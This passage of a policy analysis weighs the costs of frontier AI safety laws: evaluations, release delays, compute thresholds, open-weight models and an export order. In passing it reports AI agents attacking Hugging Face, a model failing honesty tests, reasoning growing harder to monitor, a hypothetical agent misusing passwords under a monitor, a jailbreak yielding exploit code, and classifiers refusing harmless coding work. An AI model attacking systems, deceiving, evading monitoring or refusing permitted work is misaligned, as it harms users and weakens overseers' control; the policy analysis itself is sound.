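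The gain, whatever its size, would go to the Treasury, so it doesn't measure what a developer spends on compliance. The estimate also covers every kind of state AI law, and most of those laws have nothing to do with frontier models. Wagener worries that a consulting firm might have to certify one model for California and another for New York. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require this, because their duties fall on the company that trained the model, and the firm can use the same model in both states.

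The same problem affects a projection cited by Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. In it, the Common Sense Institute estimates that Colorado's AI law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. That law dealt with discrimination by AI systems, not with the training of frontier models, and Colorado has since rewritten it.

Nagrath writes of "significant compliance costs" under the EU Act, but the amounts she gives are for fines, which a company pays only if it breaks the rules. Fines still matter to a company that isn't sure what the rules require. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, so the Act's 3% limit for general-purpose models would allow a fine of about $8.5 billion. If Microsoft saw a 1% chance of such a fine each year, removing that chance would be worth up to $85 million a year, which is more than the cost of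 100 compliance staff. Clear guidance from the AI Office might therefore save large companies more than shorter forms would.

### What Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company, as Dario Amodei had proposed. CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* reported that each company would commit at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for these evaluations.

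According to Accenture's press release, Accenture and Anthropic each expect to put at least $1 billion of their own money into "AI safety" over the period. These are spending plans, not a contract price, and "AI safety" could include much more than evaluation. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, but the fee could be far below $1 billion. In a blog post quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic said the exact details were "still being worked out".

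The money is not a compliance cost either, because no law required the arrangement. If Congress later made embedded evaluators compulsory, little of Anthropic's spending would count as a cost of the law under the European Commission's method, which subtracts "business as usual" costs, while a competitor without evaluators would bear the full cost.

The plan does give a rough idea of what close outside supervision, such as the continuing assessment in the FRONTIER Act, could cost. Spread evenly over five years, $1 billion is $200 million a year. That is a lot for testing but little for Anthropic, which spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), or about $200 million every four days.

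Making evaluators more independent could make evaluations more expensive. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier AI companies. That condition would reduce the number of eligible firms. Anthropic wants a common fund or governments to pay eventually, which would shift the cost to other developers or taxpayers rather than reduce it. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, may pay for its own participation, in which case some of the cost wouldn't appear in Anthropic's accounts.

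### Staff and computing power

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which discusses the prospectus the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The imagined team of 100 would be about 2% of that workforce. Anthropic also had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so a salary bill of €29 million would hardly affect its plans.

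Salaries may understate the cost of compliance when skilled people are scarce. Anthropic's revenue over the previous year was $6.6 million per employee. By that measure, moving 100 people from product work to compliance would cost $660 million in revenue. This is surely too high, because most of the revenue depends on computing power and models that the company would still have. The true cost of moving a researcher is between the salary and the average revenue per employee, and depends on whether the company can hire a replacement.

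The computing power used for safety tests is harder to estimate from outside. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic treats its computing capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides that capacity among training, research and customers. If legally required tests used 1% of it, they would cost about $180 million a year at the rate of spending in early 2026, more than five times the cost of the 100 staff.

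A rule that reserved a fixed share of computing power for safety research, as the AI Futures Project has proposed, would be more expensive still. Five percentage points of Anthropic's computing spending come to about $0.9 billion a year. That capacity would have to come from serving customers or from research into stronger models. Gan compares the two options in a theoretical model that also includes customers' losses. Customers get less service now if the capacity comes from them, whereas taking it from research makes them wait longer for better models and for the capacity that the research would free up when it ended. Taking it from research does less harm if customers couldn't use much of that extra capacity anyway.

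In Gan's main scenario, customers lose the equivalent of about two months of normal service over a year and a half. If the laboratory spends the freed computing power on safety, with more of it early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the starting risk. The starting risks and the effectiveness of safety research are assumptions, so the result can't show that a real rule would be worth two months of service. It does suggest that the main burden of an ambitious safety rule could fall on customers through worse or later service, which wouldn't appear in a developer's compliance budget.

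### What a month's delay costs

According to thezvi, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, a pace of about $67 billion a year. Suppose a new model would add $6.5 billion a year, slightly less than a tenth of that. If a legal duty delayed its release by a month, the company would receive about $0.54 billion ($6.5 billion ÷ 12) later than planned.

The company loses the $0.54 billion, rather than receiving it later, if the next model replaces this one on the original date, because this one then sells for 11 months instead of 12. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps about 66 cents of each dollar after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing, so the lost sales would leave it about $0.36 billion worse off. That is about half of the $693 million operating loss for the first half of 2026 reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO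 filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

If the successor also comes a month later, the model still sells for a full year, and the company loses only the return it could have earned by having the money sooner. At 10% a year, waiting a month for a year's sales would cost about $36 million after the same expenses, a tenth of what the delay would cost if the successor came on schedule.

Only the delay that the law adds should count. The EU's Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A company that would have tested for 15 business days anyway waits one extra week, which defers about $125 million of sales. If it can run the tests while it prepares the launch, it might not have to wait at all.

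A shortage of computing power could reduce the loss further. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its capacity. A company that already sells everything its chips can produce gains from a new model mainly by charging more or serving customers more cheaply, and it can keep selling the old model in the meantime.

The Future Society's analysis puts the whole cost of outside evaluation at €410,201. This includes the evaluators' time but not the cost to the developer of delaying a release or repairing a model that fails. The analysis assumes that nine out of ten of the largest models will fail their first outside evaluation and need another, which takes three months. If the release had to wait for the second evaluation, the average delay would be 2.7 months, and about $1.5 billion in revenue from the model in this example would arrive later than planned.

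The table compares several costs with a delay to the same model, which would bring in about $18 million a day.

| Cost | Amount | Delay that defers the same amount of sales |
|---|---|---|
| The Future Society's total for a model of 10^26 operations | €1.4 million | About 2 hours |
| The same total with 100 people for a year | €29.8 million | About 2 days |
| Computing power for tests, if they use 1% of Anthropic's total | About $180 million a year | 10 days |
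| Anthropic's planned safety investment, announced with Accenture | At least $200 million a year | 11 days |

A delay of a few weeks would therefore cost a frontier developer more than the other items in the table if the developer lost those sales for good. The direct costs are larger only if the law adds little or no delay, or if the sales merely come later. None of the estimates by The Future Society, CCIA and Nagrath measures this delay. CCIA lists delayed launches among the ways state laws slow the use of AI, but doesn't say how long the delays last or what they cost a developer.

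The developer's loss also differs from the public's. If customers buy a rival's model during the wait, the developer loses the sale but the customers still get most of the benefit. When a law delays every developer equally, each loses less business because fewer customers can switch. But the customers then have to wait, and their loss can exceed the lost sales, because many would have gained more from the model than they paid for it. A fair estimate would count what customers lose and leave out sales that only move from one company to another.

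### Sales that safeguards prevent

Safeguards can also cost sales after a model's release. If they made a model slightly less useful and Anthropic's sales fell by 1%, the company would lose about $0.67 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. That is more than the cost of a one-month delay in the example, and the losses would continue for as long as the model was on the market, whereas a delay happens only once per model.

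The alignment tax may be one of the largest costs, but it is one of the hardest to express in money. A three-point fall on a test of general knowledge doesn't show how many customers would leave. Some would leave because the model refuses harmless questions, while others might pay more for an agent they could trust with their passwords.

Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. On revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. A rule that made the company find and cut off all these customers would cost it that revenue, plus the cost of the checks. But some of them are probably rival laboratories that use Claude's answers to train their own models, and Anthropic has reasons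 to stop those even without a rule.

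## Whether the cost falls on small developers and open models

Much of a developer's compliance spending hardly grows with the developer's size. A safety framework takes about as long to write for ten thousand customers as for ten million, and The Future Society's estimate of compliance costs rose by only 72% for a model trained with 100 times the computation. Costs that are trivial for the market leader are a heavy burden for a challenger, so the leader has a reason to welcome them. Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that companies bend regulation to serve themselves instead of the public.

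Suppose compliance costs every developer $30 million a year, roughly the salaries of 100 people, regardless of size. The leader in this table spends about what Anthropic would spend on computing in a year at its early 2026 rate. The other two companies are invented.

| Developer | Yearly spending | Compliance as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Market leader | $18 billion | 0.17% |
| Challenger | $500 million | 6% |
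| Start-up | $50 million | 60% |

A leader with annual revenue of $67 billion could recover the cost by raising its prices less than 0.05%, while a challenger with revenue of $300 million would have to raise its own by 10%, even though customers may choose it mainly for its low prices.

Delay also hurts a small company more. If a rule holds up a release by a month, the leader can keep selling its older models. The start-up, if it has only one product, spends another $4 million of its investors' money with nothing to sell. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, calls proposals for testing before release "a DMV for AI", after the American driver-licensing offices notorious for their queues. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation, which is true, but an industry can thrive while few new companies enter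 it. Two manufacturers build most of the world's large airliners, for example, although safety rules are only one of the reasons.

### The case against Anthropic

Sacks has made the capture argument most persistently. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

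A year later Sacks questioned the compute threshold in the draft bill that Anthropic had given to lawmakers. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 operations were still the frontier. He granted that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but he expected the draft to "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, after Dario Amodei published his principles for legislation, Sacks argued that the cutoff would impose costs on developers of less capable systems, which richer companies could absorb more easily, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The leading models take about 10^27 operations, 100 times the threshold. Sacks replied to Amodei on X that "The regulatory capture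 could not be more obvious", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

This dispute is mostly about which developers a rule should cover. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reports that in September Sacks described Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly and told them to stop asking for evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". If the two are that far ahead, a rule that covered only them would impose no direct cost on their competitors.

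Anthropic's published position is closer to such a rule than Sacks suggests. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill grew out of a framework from June. Under that framework, the duties would apply only to companies that develop very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. If the bill applies the same test, a start-up that trains a model above 10^25 operations would have no duties until it passed one of those financial thresholds. Sacks's word "eventually" is still partly justified, because a fixed dollar threshold covers more companies as the industry grows.

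But exempting small companies doesn't rule out capture. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* recalls that Gerard Swope, president of General Electric during the Great Depression, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high. His plan applied only to firms with at least 50 employees. A cartel mainly has to stop its large members from competing, so it can leave the small ones alone. The article argues that slowing development would let today's leaders cut their spending on new models without fear of being overtaken. That objection carries some weight against a compulsory waiting period between models, but little against the laws now in force, none of which limits how fast a company develops its next model.

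The companies' behaviour is ambiguous evidence of who bears the cost. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed Illinois's SB 315, while a network backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* takes the endorsements as a sign that the two companies don't expect compliance to be onerous. That may be why they supported the law. It applies only to the very largest developers, so it can't burden start-ups directly.

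Capture could also make a law too weak. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi discusses a reply to critics by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino listed four main criticisms of the draft, and the compute threshold wasn't among them. Most were that the draft asked too little, for example that it overrode too much state law and made it too hard for the government to block a dangerous model. On that last point, thezvi suspects that Anthropic put its business interests first. If he is right, the remedy is a stricter law for the largest companies, which could still exempt smaller ones, as Sacks demands.

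### Who falls below the line

Lawmakers use training computation as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins and because more computation generally makes a model more capable. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, call such thresholds simple but imprecise. A threshold can't measure danger directly, but it spares the great majority of companies from having to prove their models harmless.

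California requires a safety framework from a developer above 10^26 operations only if it also takes in more than $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the June 2026 federal draft used the same revenue figure and required independent audits every six months only for companies above it.

The EU's duties for models with systemic risk have no revenue test. If the challenger in the table trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, it would have no duties under California's law but would have all the duties in Article 55. The Act's fines could also take a larger share of a small company's turnover. A developer with a turnover of €50 million could in principle lose 30% of it to the €15 million maximum, while a very large company could lose no more than 3%. The Commission must keep its fines proportionate,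 so a fine of 30% is unlikely.

A revenue test protects challengers well, but it is a poor measure of danger because a laboratory with rich investors and no customers can build a very powerful model. The FRONTIER Act would apply its heavier duties only to developers with both high revenue and high AI spending. Anthropic's framework would require only one of the two, which makes it better at covering a wealthy laboratory that sells nothing.

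Most small companies never train a large model. They adapt an existing one, for instance by training it further on legal documents. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 10^25, and a law firm that used 10^22 would be a thousand times below it.

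The margin is wide in practice. In three families of adapted models that Pistillo and Villalobos examined, the extra training took less than a tenth of the original computation. They found a small but statistically significant gain in general performance, of about 2%, once the extra training reached 14.4% of the original computation, and recommended that American rules count it from 15%. The EU's threshold is more than twice as high, so it favours small companies but covers fewer adapted models. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have used an absolute figure instead, covering anyone who spent more than $10 million adapting a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

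The one-third rule has an exception for companies that can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model's training took, a figure developers often keep secret. Such a company must use a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. If the original took 10^27 operations, the company would become a provider after adding a third of one percent of that amount, rather than a third. Few small companies could afford even that much computation today, but requiring developers to tell their customers the figure would remove the problem.

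### Why a fixed line catches more models every year

Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models trained with more than 10^25 operations at the end of 2024, and none known to have used more than 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) lists about 30 models above 10^25 four months later, and two above 10^26.

| | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
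| December 2024 | About 20 | None known |
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| End of 2028, median forecast | 165 | 81 |
| End of 2028, 90% range | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

If the number of models grew steadily from the April 2025 counts to the median forecasts, roughly 60 would exceed the EU's threshold and 10 would exceed California's at the end of 2026. These rough interpolations don't show how many companies are involved, because one developer often trains several models. The think tank ITIF counted 12 developers that had probably crossed the EU's threshold, and the American laws apply to only a handful.

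Kumar and Manning first projected the world's total computing power for AI. They averaged growth estimates of 3.4 and 6.3 times a year from two sources, giving the lower one three times the weight, and got about 4.1. They then assumed that 40% of this computing power would go into training models for release, falling to 30% from 2027, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

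The result could be too high or too low. Some of these models will never be sold in the EU, and some may not count as general-purpose. But the database covers only notable models, so it probably misses some smaller ones.

The counts rise because the threshold is fixed while the computation used to train leading models grows by four or five times a year. At 4.5 times a year, it grows about 90-fold in three years, so a threshold set at the level of today's largest model would then be about 1% of the largest model's computation. This is roughly the gap Sacks complained about. Training also takes fewer chips as they improve. In the lower projection, chip efficiency rises by 1.65 times a year, so a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 2,200 in three years. A company that can't afford such a run today could then pay for one, and would come under a law written with its largest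 rivals in mind.

A threshold that rises with the largest model would avoid this. If a law covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest yet trained, the median forecast is that it would apply to a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Regulators could plan for that number, and challengers would stay exempt until their models came within that range.

A model doesn't become safer because somebody else has trained a larger one. If training with 10^25 operations is enough to produce a model that can help make a biological weapon, the presence of dozens of small developers with such models is a reason for more oversight. If it isn't enough, the threshold was too low from the start. A threshold that rises as the largest models grow suits risks that appear first in the most capable models, as loss of control probably does. For risks that arise at a known level of capability, lawmakers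 need a fixed threshold, preferably one based on tests of what a model can do.

The EU's law lets the Commission change the threshold and lets a provider argue that its model is an exception, although a small company may struggle to afford the lawyers and evaluations this requires. Raising the threshold for the most expensive duties, while still requiring incident reports for all models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, would remove much of the burden and preserve some early warning.

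### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can run and change the model on their own computers. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, observes that proposed rules too often assume one company controls a product's distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. For this reason, some of the duties described earlier don't fit open models.

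| Task | Model offered as a service | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate before release | Possible | Possible |
| Filter questions and answers | Possible | Users can remove the filter |
| Limit access to vetted users | Possible | Impossible |
| Correct a fault | Replace the model for everyone | Publish a new version, while old copies remain |
| Report serious incidents | Possible from the company's own records | Possible only if somebody tells the company |
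| Withdraw the model | Possible | Stop distributing it, without recovering existing copies |

The law doesn't forbid developers from publishing model weights. The EU even exempts open models without systemic risk from much of its documentation duty if their licence is genuinely free (one that bars commercial use doesn't qualify). SB 53 treats open and closed models mostly alike. Its security provisions cover unreleased weights, so they stop applying to a model's weights once the developer publishes them.

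The main difficulty is that publication can't be reversed, so a developer has to judge before release whether the risk will be acceptable after users have removed every safeguard outside the model.

Suppose the coding agent uses a password without permission in 2% of trials, and its developer has set a limit of 0.5%. If the developer runs the agent on its own computers, a monitor that blocks 95% of these attempts brings the rate down to 0.1%, and the developer may release the agent without further alignment work. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't count on anyone using the monitor, so it must train the agent until the rate falls below 0.5% without one. The same limit therefore requires more alignment work from an open developer than from a closed one.

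Alignment work on an open model protects people better against accidents than against deliberate misuse. Ordinary users have no reason to make an agent careless with passwords, but someone who wants help with a weapon has reason to retrain a model until it stops refusing. Pistillo and Villalobos note that such fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training. To keep the most dangerous knowledge from such people, a developer can remove it from the training data or keep the weights private.

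Keeping models private also reduces safety in some ways. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform used GLM, an open Chinese model, to analyse the attack, according to The American Conservative. It couldn't use Anthropic's models because their safeguards blocked questions about cybersecurity. The incident shows that refusals can hinder defenders as well as attackers, though one case can't show that open models make the world safer on balance. The article raises the possibility that open models are "the real target" of the rules Anthropic wants, but acknowledges that Amodei doesn't mention them. The burden would be the same without that intention, because it comes from the duties themselves.

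Open models also have powerful supporters. Slater reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter in the summer of 2026 asking for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. Nvidia and Microsoft sell the computing power that open models run on, so they also have a commercial interest. In California, open-source developers found provisions that didn't fit their work and persuaded lawmakers to change them. Slater warns that finding such provisions and getting them changed takes technical and legal expertise, which a small project is unlikely to have.

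### What happened after the EU's data protection law

Nobody has yet measured how the AI laws affect competition, but economists have studied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an earlier European law that imposed similar paperwork. It governs how companies handle personal data and took effect in May 2018.

Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Their economic model of the market suggested that in the long run the law would reduce both the use of apps and their benefit to consumers by about a third. The law reached the whole store at once, so its effect is hard to separate from other changes at the time. The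 estimate also leaves out gains in privacy.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examined more than 27,000 popular websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared overall, but the law's effect persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators had watched most closely.

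The app figures are a poor guide to frontier models. The GDPR applies even to a one-person company that handles personal data, whereas the AI laws' heaviest duties begin at a size that few companies reach. One person can also write an app in a few weeks, so a modest legal cost can decide whether it is worth publishing. The Future Society estimates that a model trained with 10^25 operations took an investment of about €235 million, a much higher barrier than the paperwork. The exit of small apps is a better guide to what could happen if lawmakers applied the same duties to every developer, or left a fixed threshold in place long enough for ordinary start-ups to reach it. The app exits also give some support to a warning from Matt Schruers of CCIA, reported by Keith, that differing state rules burden smaller businesses most and could lead some services to leave a state.

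The website study is more relevant because the customers in it chose which suppliers to drop. A bank that wants a chatbot may prefer a large developer with a published safety framework and an outside auditor to a start-up that the law exempts from both. The start-up saves money through the exemption but may lose the contract as a result. It could reduce that disadvantage by voluntarily publishing a short framework, if regulators offered a simple template that customers trusted.

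## Whether the rules change how models are built and released

A developer can spend heavily on compliance and still release the same model on the same day as it would have without the law. Companies rarely reveal what they would have done otherwise, so a law's effect is hard to measure. The evidence is clearest on release dates. European law has delayed a fair number of AI products, but mostly through rules on personal data and competition. The most abrupt interruption of 2026 came from an American export order.

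### Delays in Europe

The most thorough count is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, relative to the United States. The paper tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

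Data protection law was the biggest obstacle, especially where companies wanted to train models on personal data. In 2024 Ireland's regulator objected to Meta's plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta stopped, and then decided not to launch its latest model in Europe, according to the think tank CEPA. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest share of the four companies.

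The table adds cases from TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, Business Standard's *Regulators refusing to engage* and Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026).

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| A Meta model, 2024 | Withheld | Data protection law |
| Apple Intelligence | Held back until a later version of the iPhone's software | Uncertainty over competition law |
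| Google's AI Overviews | Nine months later than in the United States, and at first in only eight countries | No single reason |
| Apple's Siri AI, 2026 | Withheld from iPhones and iPads | Competition law, according to Apple |
| Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, 2026 | Largely unavailable in October | No single reason |
| GPT-5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind, 2026 | Selected organisations only | The developers' own limits on access |
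| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Suspended, as it was worldwide | American export controls |

Apple planned to offer Siri AI to Europeans on its Mac computers, watches and headsets, but not on iPhones or iPads. It blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that it says would force it to give any virtual assistant direct access to users' private data. That is Apple's side of a dispute with the European Commission. The AI Act covers a model whatever device it runs on, so it can't explain why Apple left out only iPhones and iPads.

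The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked Apple's delays to competition law, Meta's to data protection law and OpenAI's to the AI Act. However, the Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't apply until August 2025, so any delay they caused before then came from companies preparing early.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any of the releases it studied. The duties applied during the last ten months of the study, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model reached the EU late. But the Commission couldn't fine companies for breaking the rules until August 2026, so this evidence only covers a period when they faced no penalty. Nagrath, who argues that large fines discourage American companies from innovating, doesn't name a model that the Act delayed.

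The Act is also less likely than a licence to delay a release. Europe has no check that a model must pass before release (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Any delay would come from a developer finishing its own assessment, or from its lawyers doubting that the assessment was good enough.

Doubts about what a rule requires can delay a model's release. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet companies held back more models in the EU than in Britain. GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement there and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. The AI Office could cause similar delays by leaving developers unsure what counts as an adequate evaluation.

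A delay can be worthwhile if it protects people. Sébastien Pant of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told Euronews that consumers "are not missing out" when a company can't guarantee that its product respects the law. That is a good argument when the developer uses the delay to fix a dangerous fault, but a weaker one when it is waiting for officials to explain a rule.

### The export order of June 2026

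On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave selected partners Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later the Commerce Department placed both under the Export Administration Regulations, according to *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026).

The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A narrower order, or a way to verify nationality, would have let its American customers keep using them.

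The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had jailbroken Fable 5, meaning they had bypassed its safeguards. They got the model to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Its earlier *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but outsiders had only its account because the government's letter gave no details of the concern.

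Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says it stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Customers regained access the next day.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity (The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and set aside computing power for government research. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners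 at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

This is the clearest case of a government changing both the release of a frontier model and its safeguards. Without the order, Anthropic would probably have treated the jailbreak as minor, because it still describes the jailbreak as minor. But the case is a poor guide to how alignment laws work. The government feared that people would misuse the model, not that the model would act against its users' wishes. The order also came without published criteria, so no developer could have prepared for it. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets a transparent and fair procedure.

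### Pauses the companies chose

OpenAI held back its models several times in the second half of 2026, although no alignment statute required it to. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release (the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, 2026). The pause also affected GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the attack, according to Insider.gr's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra came out several weeks late because OpenAI was rebuilding its safety tools (The Free Press Journal, *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*). OpenAI then cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*).

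The law may still have influenced these decisions. Under SB 53, releasing a model that failed a test promised in OpenAI's published framework could be illegal. But California's maximum fine is far smaller than the cost of a month's delay, so it can't explain the pauses on its own. The EU's much larger fines might have mattered more, since the Commission gained the power to impose them only weeks after the attack.

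OpenAI also had reasons unrelated to regulators. It had learned of the attack only after Hugging Face made it public, which was embarrassing and suggested its monitoring was inadequate. A model that fails honesty tests is also hard to sell to a business that wants to delegate work to it.

Anthropic's restraint is equally hard to attribute to the rules. Earlier in 2026 it gave its Mythos model only to vetted partners. Kuśmierz (2026), in *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, notes that Anthropic has signed the Code of Practice and that the limited release fits the EU's guidance on reducing systemic risk, which suggests staged access and vetted users. But Anthropic said it wanted to prevent cybercrime and give defenders time to prepare, and it might have done the same without any code. The 14-day wait it later adopted before using new models to build their successors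 goes further than any law in force.

When a company already agrees with a rule, it is hard to tell whether the rule changed its behavior. A reluctant company would provide better evidence. If Meta, which refused to sign the Code, began to use outside evaluators or hold back models after the Commission gained its powers in August 2026, the law would be a much more likely cause.

### Changes inside the laboratory

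Some developers put more people and computing power into safety in 2026. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards against cyberattacks. This was before the export order, though SB 53 and the EU's duties already applied. Anthropic attributes the effort to the model's unusual hacking ability and doesn't mention a legal duty.

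OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that the company was devoting more computing power and effort to safety, security and alignment than ever. Insider.gr's account of his remarks includes no figures, and the amount of computing power used for safety can rise while its share of the total falls. If a laboratory uses 5 of its 100 units of computing power for safety one year and 6 of 200 the next, the share drops from 5% to 3%. The share matters because a more capable model generally needs more testing.

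The EU's Code also gives developers a reason to keep a model's written reasoning readable, since they must tell the AI Office if it becomes harder to follow. But researchers have found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to The Free Press Journal. OpenAI has signed the Code and released Astra anyway, which isn't a breach because the Code doesn't forbid such a change. The duty to report didn't prevent a decline, though the reasoning might have become even less readable without the Code.

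A company's proposals have also gone further than the law on tests during training. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set out a plan for structured safety documentation before each stage of training, which the EU, California and New York don't yet require.

The Act's effect is easiest to see in what companies publish. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* examined the summaries of training data that Article 53 requires. Developers often treat their training data as a trade secret, so many of the 39 published summaries probably wouldn't exist without the Act. But 20 were still missing when the Commission's enforcement powers began, so the duty had only partly worked without penalties. The summaries also don't show whether developers changed how they trained their models.

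### The alignment tax in finished products

If a law did make developers do more alignment work, the alignment tax might also rise. Customers mostly notice this tax when a finished product refuses harmless requests.

For example, Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, because this makes dangerous ones less likely to get through. It made this safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch. The classifier it added in June blocks even more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many. It sends each blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer.

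As an invented example, suppose Fable 5 completes 80% of coding tasks, Opus 4.8 completes 70%, and the classifier diverts 5% of harmless tasks from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8.

| What happens to blocked tasks | Calculation | Tasks completed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The older model does them | 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 70% | 79.5% | 0.5 points |
| Nobody does them | 0.95 × 80% | 76% | 4 points |

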